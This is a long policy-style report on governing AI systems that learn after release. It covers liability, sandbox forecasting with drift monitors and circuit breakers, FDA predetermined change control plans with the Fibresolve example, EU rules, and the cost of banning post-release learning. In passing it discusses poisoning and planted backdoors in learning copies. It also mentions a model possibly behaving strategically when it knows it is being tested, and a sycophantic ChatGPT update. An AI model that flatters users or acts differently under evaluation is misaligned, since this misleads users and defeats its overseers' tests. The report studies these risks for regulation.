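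The example is already close to practice. An insurer that retrains a model through Microsoft's Foundry platform approves each change itself, so it could hardly call the result an accident. Liability is even easier to assign in central live learning. Cursor controls the whole process, and a programmer who presses Tab doesn't know how she is changing the model, so it would be odd to blame her for the outcome. Liability is hardest to assign when weights adapt automatically to a single customer, and products like that are still mostly at the research stage.

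Even there, good records would help a court. If the software company had kept monthly copies of the agent's model, an expert could run the same insurance applications through each copy to find out when the unfair rejections began. A notes file would be easier to examine, since the expert could read it. Either way, someone has to keep records of how a particular customer works, and Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring individual copies could raise serious privacy concerns. He also doubts that suing users who deliberately corrupt a model will be enough, because some will be hard to find and others won't have the money to pay.

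### Frozen models gain abilities too

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, question a different assumption behind release tests, that a model's abilities come mainly from its training. People can get much more out of a model without changing its weights by letting it compute for longer on each problem, connecting it to better software, or giving it data that its developer doesn't have.

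A technique that combines many attempts at a problem let a Qwen model with about 4 billion weights perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They expect these gains to spread, because training a frontier model is expensive but a method for using one better can be copied for free.

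They treat continual learning as a further gain that may become important later. They say monitoring after release might help catch a model that drifts, though a lot depends on how companies build the learning. More generally, they want testers to ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, and rules that cover the companies, agents and cloud services around the model as well as the model itself.

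They acknowledge two objections. The first is that the base model may still set the real limits, since most of the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. The second is that many of the alternatives are hard to carry out. For example, checking the identity of cloud customers can conflict with privacy rules, and nobody has studied in depth whether monitoring at that level would work. They reply to the first objection that tests of the model are still necessary but no longer sufficient. That seems right, and it limits what a freeze can achieve, because a frozen model's test results also go out of date when somebody builds better software around it.

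### Testing how behaviour develops

Pacchiardi, Barez and colleagues offer the most developed answer for systems that learn. They accept that nobody can test a general-purpose system after every update if each user's copy changes separately. They propose that testers study how copies tend to change over time, then forecast how a particular copy will change.

A company that wants to sell a coding assistant whose weights adapt to each team could first run 200 copies in a closed test environment, giving each one 500 sessions of simulated work. After every 50 sessions, testers would pause the learning and measure each copy's abilities and refusals before resuming it. This would produce 2,000 sets of results instead of one, and testers could see whether refusals declined steadily, dropped suddenly or stayed the same.

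The simulated work should come from several sources. Testers can write some of it, including deliberate attacks. Simulated users should react to what the assistant does, since its answers affect what people ask next. Some copies should also choose their own tasks, because what an agent chooses to read partly determines what it learns.

The records would then be used to train a monitor, a separate predictive model. Given a copy's present state and the work it is about to do, the monitor would estimate, for example, the chance that the copy's refusal rate will fall below 90 percent within the next 20 sessions. It should also report its uncertainty and raise an alarm when a copy becomes hard to predict or its inputs look like an attack. Bigelow and colleagues built an early version for learning within a session, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence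 accumulates in its context window.

Simulated users are a weak point of the sandbox, as they are of Cursor's practice environments, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system might behave strategically if it knows it is being tested. The sandbox could also miss rare failures. If none of 200 copies goes wrong, the true failure rate is probably below 3/200, or 1.5 percent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. With a million customers, that would still allow for up to 15,000 bad copies, even if the simulated work perfectly matched real work.

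### Two limits on forecasting

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles that more testing might not overcome, both from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

A learning system might be extremely sensitive to small differences. If two copies start almost alike, the gap between them after n sessions could grow roughly as

gap(n) = gap(0) · e^(λn)

where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed. If λ is about 0.69, the gap doubles every session. A difference a thousand times too small to matter would then matter after ten sessions, and measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would buy only about ten more. Weather forecasts fail beyond a certain range for this reason, although the physics is well understood. A monitor trained in the sandbox would be little use beyond that horizon.

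A system might also have several states that it can settle into, called attractors. For example, an assistant that learns from ratings and starts out slightly flattering may attract users who enjoy flattery, whose ratings then make it more flattering. One that starts out slightly blunt may become blunter in the same way. If every copy in the sandbox started out blunt, the testers would never see the flattering state. An attacker could deliberately look for a state that testers missed, and the bad behaviour might continue long after the attack stopped.

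Both problems are much easier to prove than to rule out. One pair of diverging copies is enough to show the sensitivity, and one unexpected destination is enough to show another attractor, but ruling either out would require knowing every state the system could reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both plausible for language models but have not measured how serious they are, which they regard as a question for experiments on today's systems.

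Pacchiardi and colleagues also think that developers could partly prevent these problems through design. A developer could limit how much a system learns before someone checks it, or install a circuit breaker that pauses the learning or restores an earlier version when the monitor can no longer track the system. A developer could also use a contractive update rule, which makes differences between copies shrink over time. This rule has a drawback they don't discuss. As the differences fade, so does some of what each copy learned from its own user. The fading would help remove a planted backdoor, but it might also remove the team's logging rule.

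Adopting these designs would be voluntary. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect market pressure and concern for reputation to persuade only some developers, and leave the connection to law for later work.

### What a freeze would preserve

Regulators learn least from release tests when a general-purpose assistant has private weights for each customer, and work on the proposed replacement, monitoring, has hardly begun for such assistants. Nobody has yet shown that a monitor can predict how such a system will develop over months of use. Until somebody does, a government that relies on release tests has a good reason to want some weights to stay frozen after testing.

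Even if weights stayed frozen, the old rules would not be enough, because an agent with a notes file also changes with use. Some experiments found that agents became less safe this way. Regulators can use the sandbox method on such agents today, whether or not models ever update their weights during use. Incident reports, update logs and a duty to keep earlier versions also don't require a fixed model.

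The need for a freeze also varies widely between products. Cursor already tests each version of its shared model before release, and a regulator could ask for better tests on the same schedule. Freezing a spam filter would mainly help scammers, and its operator can rerun the full test after every nightly update because the filter does one measurable job.

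## How do medical regulators let approved AI products change?

Medical regulators can already approve a product together with some of its future changes. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can file a predetermined change control plan with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan lists changes the maker may want to make later and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

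Applying again after each change is slow. Innolitics, a consultancy, reviewed the AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026 and found that the ordinary route took a median of 170.5 days from application to decision (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026). At that pace, a company that retrained its software every month and applied each time would have five or six applications waiting at once.

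### What Congress allowed

Device makers reach the American market by three main routes. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective. Most others need only clearance (also called 510(k)), which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, the "predicate". The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that carry less risk but have no predicate. Nearly all AI devices go through clearance. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, made up of 1,553 clearances, 40 De Novo decisions and 21 premarket approvals.

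A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress created an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for changes consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved or cleared. The section applies to devices of every kind and doesn't mention AI or learning.

Congress requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product approved on the promise that it will improve with use.

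Congress also limited which version of a product other applicants can use as a predicate, the existing device to which they compare their own. If a maker changes its scan-reading software five times under its plan, a rival seeking clearance by comparison has to use the original version. This prevents changes that the FDA never reviewed individually from becoming the standard for other products. Under the FDA's guidance, a changed version can serve as a predicate only after it has gone through a new application.

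### The three parts of a plan

The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The reissued version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts for a plan: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI, still treats the August 2025 version as the agency's framework. The guidance is non-binding, but a maker that ignored it would have to persuade the FDA's reviewers some other way.

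One hypothetical device in the December 2024 text analyzes chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If a tube seems misplaced, the software moves that X-ray up the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more brands of X-ray machine.

The description of modifications would list those two changes and the reason for each. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. It accepts better accuracy from retraining on the same kind of data, new inputs (such as another brand of scanner or the patient's age), and better performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. Every change has to stay within the device's intended use. The maker also has to say how often it expects to update the device, which can range from once a year or less to continuously.

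The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It has four parts:

- **Data.** The maker explains where new X-rays will come from and who decides the right answer for each one. It keeps the test X-rays away from the people developing the model, and they should generally come from different hospitals than the training X-rays. The FDA also asks how the maker will stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data, which is the poisoning problem that worries chatbot companies.
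- **Retraining.** The maker names the parts of the model that may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the kind of data coming in.
- **Testing.** The maker sets the pass marks in advance. If an update fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it has to record the result and keep the update off the market.
- **Release.** The maker explains how it will tell hospitals what changed and how it will watch the new version in use. The FDA asks whether users can decline an update, and whether the maker has a plan for going back to the previous version.

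The FDA asks device makers to compare a new version with both the latest version and the original. Suppose a device detects misplaced tubes, and its maker's plan allows the detection rate to fall by up to 10 percentage points. If three updates in a row each lowered the rate by 4 points, each would pass against the version before it, but the third would fail because it would be 12 points worse than the original. California's law on frontier AI doesn't clearly require developers to make both comparisons.

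In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the device becomes less accurate for some groups of patients. The maker also assesses how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. In the feeding-tube example, the maker would have to consider whether a model retrained on X-rays from one brand of machine might do worse on X-rays from another.

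### Automatic updates and local updates

The FDA distinguishes automatic updates, or "continuous learning", which software makes by itself, from updates that need a person's input, review or decision. A maker has to state in its plan's description which kind each change is. The agency is willing to consider plans with automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. A maker could, for example, let an alarm adjust its own sensitivity every week between two fixed limits. The FDA also recommends discussing automatic updates with its staff before applying.

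A plan must also specify whether each update will go to every device on the market or only to some. The guidance allows a device to change for one hospital or even one patient, as long as the maker explains what local conditions justify the difference. In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings. Its maker retrains the model for patients with a particular condition at particular sites, tests it against their outcomes, and installs the new version only at those sites. The label has to tell users how the updated model accounts for local experience.

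Combining the two options gives a device that retrains itself separately at each hospital, much as a coding assistant's weights might adapt to one team. The guidance doesn't forbid this, but the maker would have to show in advance that its tests would catch a bad update at any hospital without a person checking the result. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

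### One real update, start to finish

Fibresolve, from the Californian company IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The disease is hard to tell apart from more than 200 other lung diseases, and doctors who can't decide from a scan may have to cut out a piece of lung, which is risky. The FDA authorised Fibresolve through the De Novo route in 2024, along with a plan for future changes. Its first big update is described in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* by Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA.

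The original version used only the scan. The update added a second neural network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the two networks' results, or uses the original version if any of the extra information is missing. In the FDA's terms this is a change of inputs, and the plan had specified it in advance.

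The protocol required the new version to meet the same targets as the old one. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the software identifies, had to be above 30 percent. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out, had to be above 80 percent. The new version also had to be "non-inferior", meaning researchers could be statistically confident it was less than ten percentage points worse than the original on each measure. The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data.

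| Measure | Minimum | Original | Update | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with the disease | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without it | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed because even the bottom of each range is far above −10. It identified three more patients with the disease and correctly ruled out three more without it. These differences are too small to show that the new version is better, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the gains modest. Passing a non-inferiority test only means that an update probably hasn't made the product much worse.

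An impact assessment should cover the risk of missing information. Breathing measurements were missing for 29 of the 300 patients, so the original version handled them. It showed no sign of doing worse on them, but only eight had the disease, which is too few to be sure. The researchers also checked subgroups and found that both versions caught only 11.8 percent of cases among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well.

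The new network was trained on the same group of patients as the original, so it did not learn from use. The plan let IMVARIA change the model's design without a new application. Fibresolve is good evidence that a plan can work for an occasional, carefully tested upgrade, but it provides little evidence about a device that learns from each day's patients.

### Changes that still need an application

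A maker can change a device if the plan lists the change and the maker follows the protocol and keeps a record. If it doesn't follow the protocol, it will probably need a new application. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply, and these also require an application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court.

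The examples in the December 2024 guidance show where the line falls.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm for patients who become unstable | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity staying within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Use on phones whose cameras meet set minimums | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients themselves |
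| Ventilator-settings software | Retraining for a group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different standard from the one in the protocol |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity, more brands of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging system sold with a drug | Faster processing, with accuracy staying above a set level | Use on a new group of patients, or with a different dose of the drug |

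The maker of the intensive-care alarm retrained its model to improve sensitivity. Sensitivity stayed the same, but the retrained model was able to predict that a patient was about to become unstable, which nobody had planned. That ability could save lives, but the maker can't advertise it without a new application because the plan contains no test for predictions.

Makers can't easily expand a plan, because the FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new application. If the FDA and a maker can't agree on a plan during the original review, the agency may authorise the device without it.

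### How many devices have plans, and how many learn

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, though the share is rising. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) counted these plans for 2023 to 2025 in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, and Innolitics has published separate counts for 2025 and for the second quarter of 2026.

| Period | AI devices authorised | With a plan | Share | Count by |
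|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% | Dabek and colleagues |
| 2025 only | 295 | 30 | 10% | Innolitics |
| April–June 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14% | Innolitics |

One of the 12 devices in the last row had received its plan in an earlier clearance. Adding the other 11 to the 43 gives 54. That excludes the first quarter of 2026, so the total by the middle of the year was probably around 60. Devices without AI can have plans too. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 170 devices of all kinds with plans by April 2026, including 34 radiology devices that use AI.

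*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues consider the low use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) a possible missed opportunity and think makers face unidentified barriers. Competing routes may partly explain this. Innolitics found that "special" clearances, a shorter review that makers can use for some changes to their own devices, took a median of 29 days. A company that changes its product once a year may prefer waiting a month to writing and defending a plan.

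Nobody seems to publish a count of authorised AI devices that learn continuously, but it is probably close to zero. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning frozen. *AEGIS* still describes them as generally locked in 2026, and notes that even a change within an approved plan needs controlled testing. The FDA has made automatic learning possible, but hardly any manufacturers have used it. Existing plans mostly cover retraining by the manufacturer, better algorithms and compatibility with more equipment.

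Outsiders also can't easily tell how good the plans are. Of the 43 that Dabek and colleagues examined, 72 percent had public documents covering the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the way the maker would notify users. In the radiology review, public documents averaged five on an eight-point scale. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or the level of drift that would trigger retraining. The FDA may have seen these details in confidential files, but a hospital choosing between two products can't compare them.

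### Do locked medical models get worse?

Hospitals buy new scanners, doctors change how they treat a disease, and the mix of patients shifts. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will keep their data relevant as each of these changes.

Measurements of the damage are harder to find, partly because nobody has to report a gradual decline. According to *AEGIS*, such a decline doesn't count as a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. If the specificity of a device like Fibresolve fell from 88 to 80 percent over several years, eight more of every 100 patients without the disease would get a wrong result. Each of those errors would look the same as the 12 the device was already making, so no single doctor would have a reason to file a report.

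A model's accuracy can depend heavily on where its data come from. On the developers' validation data, the original version of Fibresolve had a sensitivity of 67 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. On the 300 test patients, sensitivity was 41.0 percent and specificity was 86.6 percent. Some of the test scans were of lower quality, but even on the good ones sensitivity was only 55.0 percent. This gap is between two sets of patients, not two dates, so it doesn't measure decay. But it suggests that a locked model could lose accuracy if a hospital's patients or scanners became less like those it trained on.

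The test data can also go out of date. The 300 patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. The comparison showed that the update was no worse than the original on those scans, but not how well either version works on a scan from 2026. A maker that kept using the same locked test set for ten years could pass every test while its product slowly got worse in hospitals.

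Evidence about bad updates is also limited. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The figures don't separate faults introduced by an update from faults the device had from the start. Nearly all the devices were locked, so the recalls do show that locked devices can fail, but there are too few learning devices to tell whether they would fail more often. OpenAI's flattering version of ChatGPT is a much better documented example of a bad update than any medical case.

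### Europe and the shared principles

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule that explicitly mentions learning systems. Products in its high-risk category, which includes many medical devices, have to pass a conformity assessment before sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". But if a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The high-risk category also covers products outside medicine, such as software that screens job applicants, so the European rule could eventually apply to many more learning systems than the FDA's.

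The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to describe future changes. "The model may improve with use" is presumably too vague, and a list of exact accuracy limits is presumably enough, but many possible descriptions fall between the two. The FDA's guidance is much more detailed, with worked examples and a list of questions for each part of the plan.

European device makers also have to follow a separate law, the Medical Device Regulation. While the AI Act was still a draft, von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn wrote in *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI* that the device rules certify software in a fixed state. If retraining substantially changes a product, a notified body (an organisation that checks products on the government's behalf) has to review it again. The two laws define a substantial change differently, so the AI Act could exempt an update that still needs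 review under the device rules.

In 2023, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published nonbinding joint principles for change plans, under which makers should define planned changes clearly and be able to verify them. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a wider group, has since issued its own guidance on change plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The guidance aims to bring national rules closer together but doesn't cover devices that aren't software.

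### Would a plan work for a general-purpose model?

MIRI's draft treaty would let a council exempt medical technology from the treaty's limits on training. A change plan is more precise, because it exempts particular changes to a particular product. It works only if the product has a narrow job and someone can count its mistakes.

Fibresolve meets both conditions. It answers one question about one disease, and surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7 percent of the test patients, so the researchers had a reliable answer to compare it with. A spam filter would also qualify, as would Bosch's maintenance models, because a machine either breaks down or doesn't. It is less clear whether Cursor's Tab model qualifies, because a suggestion that programmers accept can still contain a bug.

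A general-purpose chatbot has no intended use in the FDA's sense, because the same person might ask it about a tax form and a chest pain on the same day. The most important limit in a plan for changing a medical product is that every change must stay within the intended use. That limit would not exclude any change if the intended use were to answer anything people ask.

Most of what a chatbot does also lacks a right answer for its maker to test against. A tissue sample can confirm a diagnosis, but no comparable test shows whether a person should have quit their job. Developers can measure some of a chatbot's work, such as mathematics, code that has to pass tests, and refusals of dangerous requests, and a plan could set minimum scores for those. But the plan would protect only what someone had thought to measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a plan written that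 spring would probably have let the flattering update through.

The hardest condition to meet is naming the changes in advance. The FDA wants a short list, but the purpose of learning from users is to pick up things the developer didn't anticipate. The intensive-care alarm gained one unexpected ability, and its maker could recognise it because the device had only one task. A general-purpose model has thousands of abilities, and training it on one thing can change others, as when fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If every unplanned ability needed a new application, a company would be applying constantly.

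Frequent updates also cause a statistical problem. Fibresolve's test allowed a 5 percent chance of passing an update that was exactly ten points worse than the original. That is reasonable for one update every year or two. A maker on Cursor's five-hour cycle that tested 1,750 such updates in a year would expect about 88 to pass by chance. Developers would also learn more about the test set each time they used it. Stricter tests and a steady supply of new test data can solve these problems for a spam filter, which gets millions of fresh messages a day. The same solution would be much harder to apply to a disease that needs surgery to confirm.

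Developers of general-purpose models could still meet several of the FDA's other requirements. They can hold back an update until it passes its tests, compare it with both the original release and the last version, tell users what changed, and keep old versions to return to. Separate weights for each customer would be much harder to cover, and the sandbox method of forecasting how copies drift is still too new for a regulator to rely on.

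The FDA now faces a version of this problem because companies want to build medical devices on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. In August, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to judge the risks of these devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. British regulators are also looking for rules that suit generative AI better, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026).

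The FDA's paper proposes to sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that gives patients general information would face lighter demands than one that can order treatment. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the idea but asks for refinements. The proposal is a sensible way to decide how strict to be, but it doesn't help a maker count the errors in an open-ended conversation.

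One way around the difficulty is to build a narrow product on a general model. A company could use such a model only to flag misplaced feeding tubes, and test the product as the FDA's guidance describes. The supplier would need to keep the underlying model fixed, or at least let the company choose when to switch versions. If the model learned every night from the supplier's other customers, the feeding-tube software would also change every night, in ways its maker had neither planned nor tested.

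## What would it cost to forbid learning after release?

The company that makes feeding-tube software would be better off if its supplier had to keep the underlying model fixed. For businesses that sell model training, or run models that go stale without it, the cost depends on the wording of the ban. A ban on live learning would stop Cursor's five-hour updates, the spam filter's nightly retraining and Lyft's dispatch algorithm. A ban on any change to a released model's weights would also stop a law firm from training a bought model on its own contracts. A ban on any lasting change would also rule out the coding assistant's notes file.

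### The businesses a broad ban would reach

A ban on weight changes would hit commercial fine-tuning most directly, but OpenAI, the best-known seller of that service, began closing it in 2026. Only a year earlier, in a report quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI had compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to "the tailored option". According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Tessl attributes the closure to stronger models needing less fine-tuning. If that is right, a ban would take little from OpenAI's customers beyond what they are already losing.

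Some of those customers feel the loss. They can keep using a tuned model only until OpenAI retires its base model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer with tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing spent on them would be wasted.

Microsoft, by contrast, kept fine-tuning available for some of the same models. In February, davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers of the Foundry platform could keep training both models, and that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions. These figures allow a rough guess at revenue. If customers paid about $3 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $3 million, so this business is probably worth millions or tens of millions of dollars.

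Other companies sell the means to train open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. Thinking Machines Lab does this through Tinker, and Prime Intellect rents out computing power and training tools. Trajectory, a start-up, wants to turn records of customers' AI agents at work into continuous training. Karanam, in *Continual Learning*, a talk that Sequoia Capital published, told potential customers that training a model on the platform takes about 15 minutes of their own effort, plus waiting time. That figure comes from a sales pitch, but a ban on weight changes would end the product outright.

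Personalised assistants would mostly keep working under a ban of this kind, because they store what they learn about a user as text. Only a rule that also covered this text would seriously restrict them.

A ban on learning after release would do the most harm to older, less glamorous systems. A bank's fraud filter has to learn the newest trick from the customers who have just fallen for it, and a recommendation feed has to find an audience for a video uploaded an hour ago. Few companies publish what frequent retraining earns them, but Lyft reported that live learning added over $30 million to its annual revenue, about one percent of its 2021 total. That is a large gain from changing one algorithm, though Lyft would still be useful to its customers without it.

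A ban on systems that change their own weights would also affect some safety tools. A robot controlled by a general-purpose model can have a second, smaller model that watches for signs of failure, so that somebody can stop the robot in time. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind that keeps learning after deployment by refitting only its final step. A ban would stop the monitor from learning but let the robot keep running. The learning monitor ranked failures better than a frozen one on four of five simulated test suites, though the margin on the main suite was small and a stricter statistical test couldn't rule out that there was no difference. It also beat a monitor that starts over whenever it detects a change on all five suites, but no single design was best on every suite.

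### What happens to frozen models in factories

Factories offer the clearest measurements, since their sensors record what the model predicted and what the machine then did. The Bosch maintenance study found that continual learning gained more than 40 percent over other ways of updating a model. A company under a weights ban couldn't use those other methods either, so a ban wouldn't necessarily raise Bosch's maintenance bill by a similar share. The figure is a better guide to the effect of restricting research. If a treaty let Bosch go on fine-tuning but stopped work on better methods, as MIRI's limits on research might, the company would forgo roughly this kind of gain.

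An older project is more informative about the effects of a complete freeze. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) built a system that learns from new sensor data while replaying selected parts of the old. Researchers on the same project also split several factories' data into five periods and tested models trained only on early data. On Bosch machining data, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.891 out of 1 in the first period and between 0.025 and 0.489 afterwards. A model for piston rods went from moderately useful to worse than always guessing the average by the second period. A third model, for cutting aircraft turbine discs, was worse than guessing the average even on data from its own period, so some of these failures came from weak models as well as outdated ones.

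Chipmakers often estimate a wafer's quality from sensor readings instead of measuring every wafer. According to *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), ageing equipment shifts those readings gradually, while maintenance, process changes and drifting sensor calibration shift them suddenly. The paper proposes adding two small adapters to the model that makes the estimates. One changes how much the model relies on the readings most prone to shift, and the other corrects a constant error in its predictions. Even this small change would alter the model's parameters as MIRI's treaty defines them, because *Article II* includes "weights and biases" and a learned correction to a constant error is a bias. The treaty would exempt the factory only because the computation is tiny, so a ban without a computation threshold would cover it.

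A company can also update its model badly and gain little. HKHLR, a German centre for high-performance computing, describes 260 experiments on forecasting industrial demand in which continual methods consistently beat both a model that never changed and one that engineers retrained on new data alone, without protecting what it had learned before. Factories often can't store enough old data to replay it in training.

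Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, found a way round this at Bosch by recovering old data from the model itself. The method relies on a mathematical property of some neural networks. When a network has trained for long enough to separate two categories, its weights θ settle close to a sum over the training examples:

θ ≈ Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(x_i; θ)

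Here x_i is an example, y_i is its category (+1 or −1), ∇f is the direction in which that example pushes the weights, and λ_i is how much it counts. Only the examples nearest the boundary between the categories count at all. Since the company knows θ, a computer can search for examples that make the equation hold, and these resemble the lost data closely enough to train on alongside the new. Janetzky and colleagues tested this on data from high-volume precision machining and on streaming machine data, and report large gains, though not in money. (A hospital might find the method less welcome, because it implies that old records are partly recoverable from the weights.)

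Learning can also make a product worse. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for updating the planning software in self-driving cars. Researchers tested how closely a planner's intended path matched a recorded human drive, then let the planner steer a simulated car. In the path test, updates seemed to improve one planner by about a metre, but it later lost the gain. In the steering test, its updated versions scored 0.135 lower than the original on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the loss came early. Updates also changed the outcome in more than a quarter of the scenarios that the new training hadn't targeted, but the average barely moved because some outcomes improved and others got worse.

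A ban would have protected passengers from that planner, but so would a decent test before release. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for spotting defective parts, similarly recommends human validation and regular audits on recent data, warning that continual systems can build up errors when nobody watches the production line.

### A legal model built on somebody else's

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency and several legal databases, has published unusually full figures on adapting a general model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists spent three months further training Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for legal, tax and news work. They had no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. The final training run cost under $450,000 in chip time. The whole programme cost about $40 million, most of it for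 research and infrastructure that the company can use again.

Chen and colleagues call this continual learning, but all of it happened before Thomson Reuters finished its model, so Thomson doesn't learn from its users. The training did change the weights of a model that Alibaba had already released, so a broad ban on altering released models would cover it, but a ban on live learning would not.

| Benchmark scores (percent) | Qwen3.5, the starting point | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8, a general model |
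|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everything | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Harvey's legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

More than a third of the 5.5-point average gain across 24 benchmarks comes from one benchmark, political neutrality. Without it, the gap between Thomson and Qwen shrinks to 3.7 points. Chen and colleagues name coding as the only domain where the model forgot a little, but its robustness score fell by more than its coding score.

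A law firm that couldn't get Thomson could buy Opus 4.8, which did equally well on these tests. But it would lose control over the model, which is the main thing Thomson Reuters wanted. A company that owns its model can keep client data in-house, choose when to update and pay only the cost of running it. Chen and colleagues also estimate that their training made up for as much as seven months of progress at the richest AI companies. A firm barred from adapting models could therefore wait about that long for a general model to catch up, as long as the ban let others keep building better general models. MIRI's treaty caps both kinds of work, so under it a general model might never catch up.

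Thomson Reuters also ran a blind comparison in which experts rated more than 3,000 conversations. Overall, they preferred Thomson to five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, clearly on legal questions and much less clearly on general ones. Thomson could search licensed legal databases and the Reuters news feed, while its rivals could search the open web. Some of its lead therefore came from documents it could look up, which it would still have under a ban on weight changes.

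### How many updates fit under the treaty's limits

Whether a size limit would catch a product that learns depends on some simple arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token. About two of them run the model forwards (a multiplication and an addition), and about four work backwards to calculate the corrections:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

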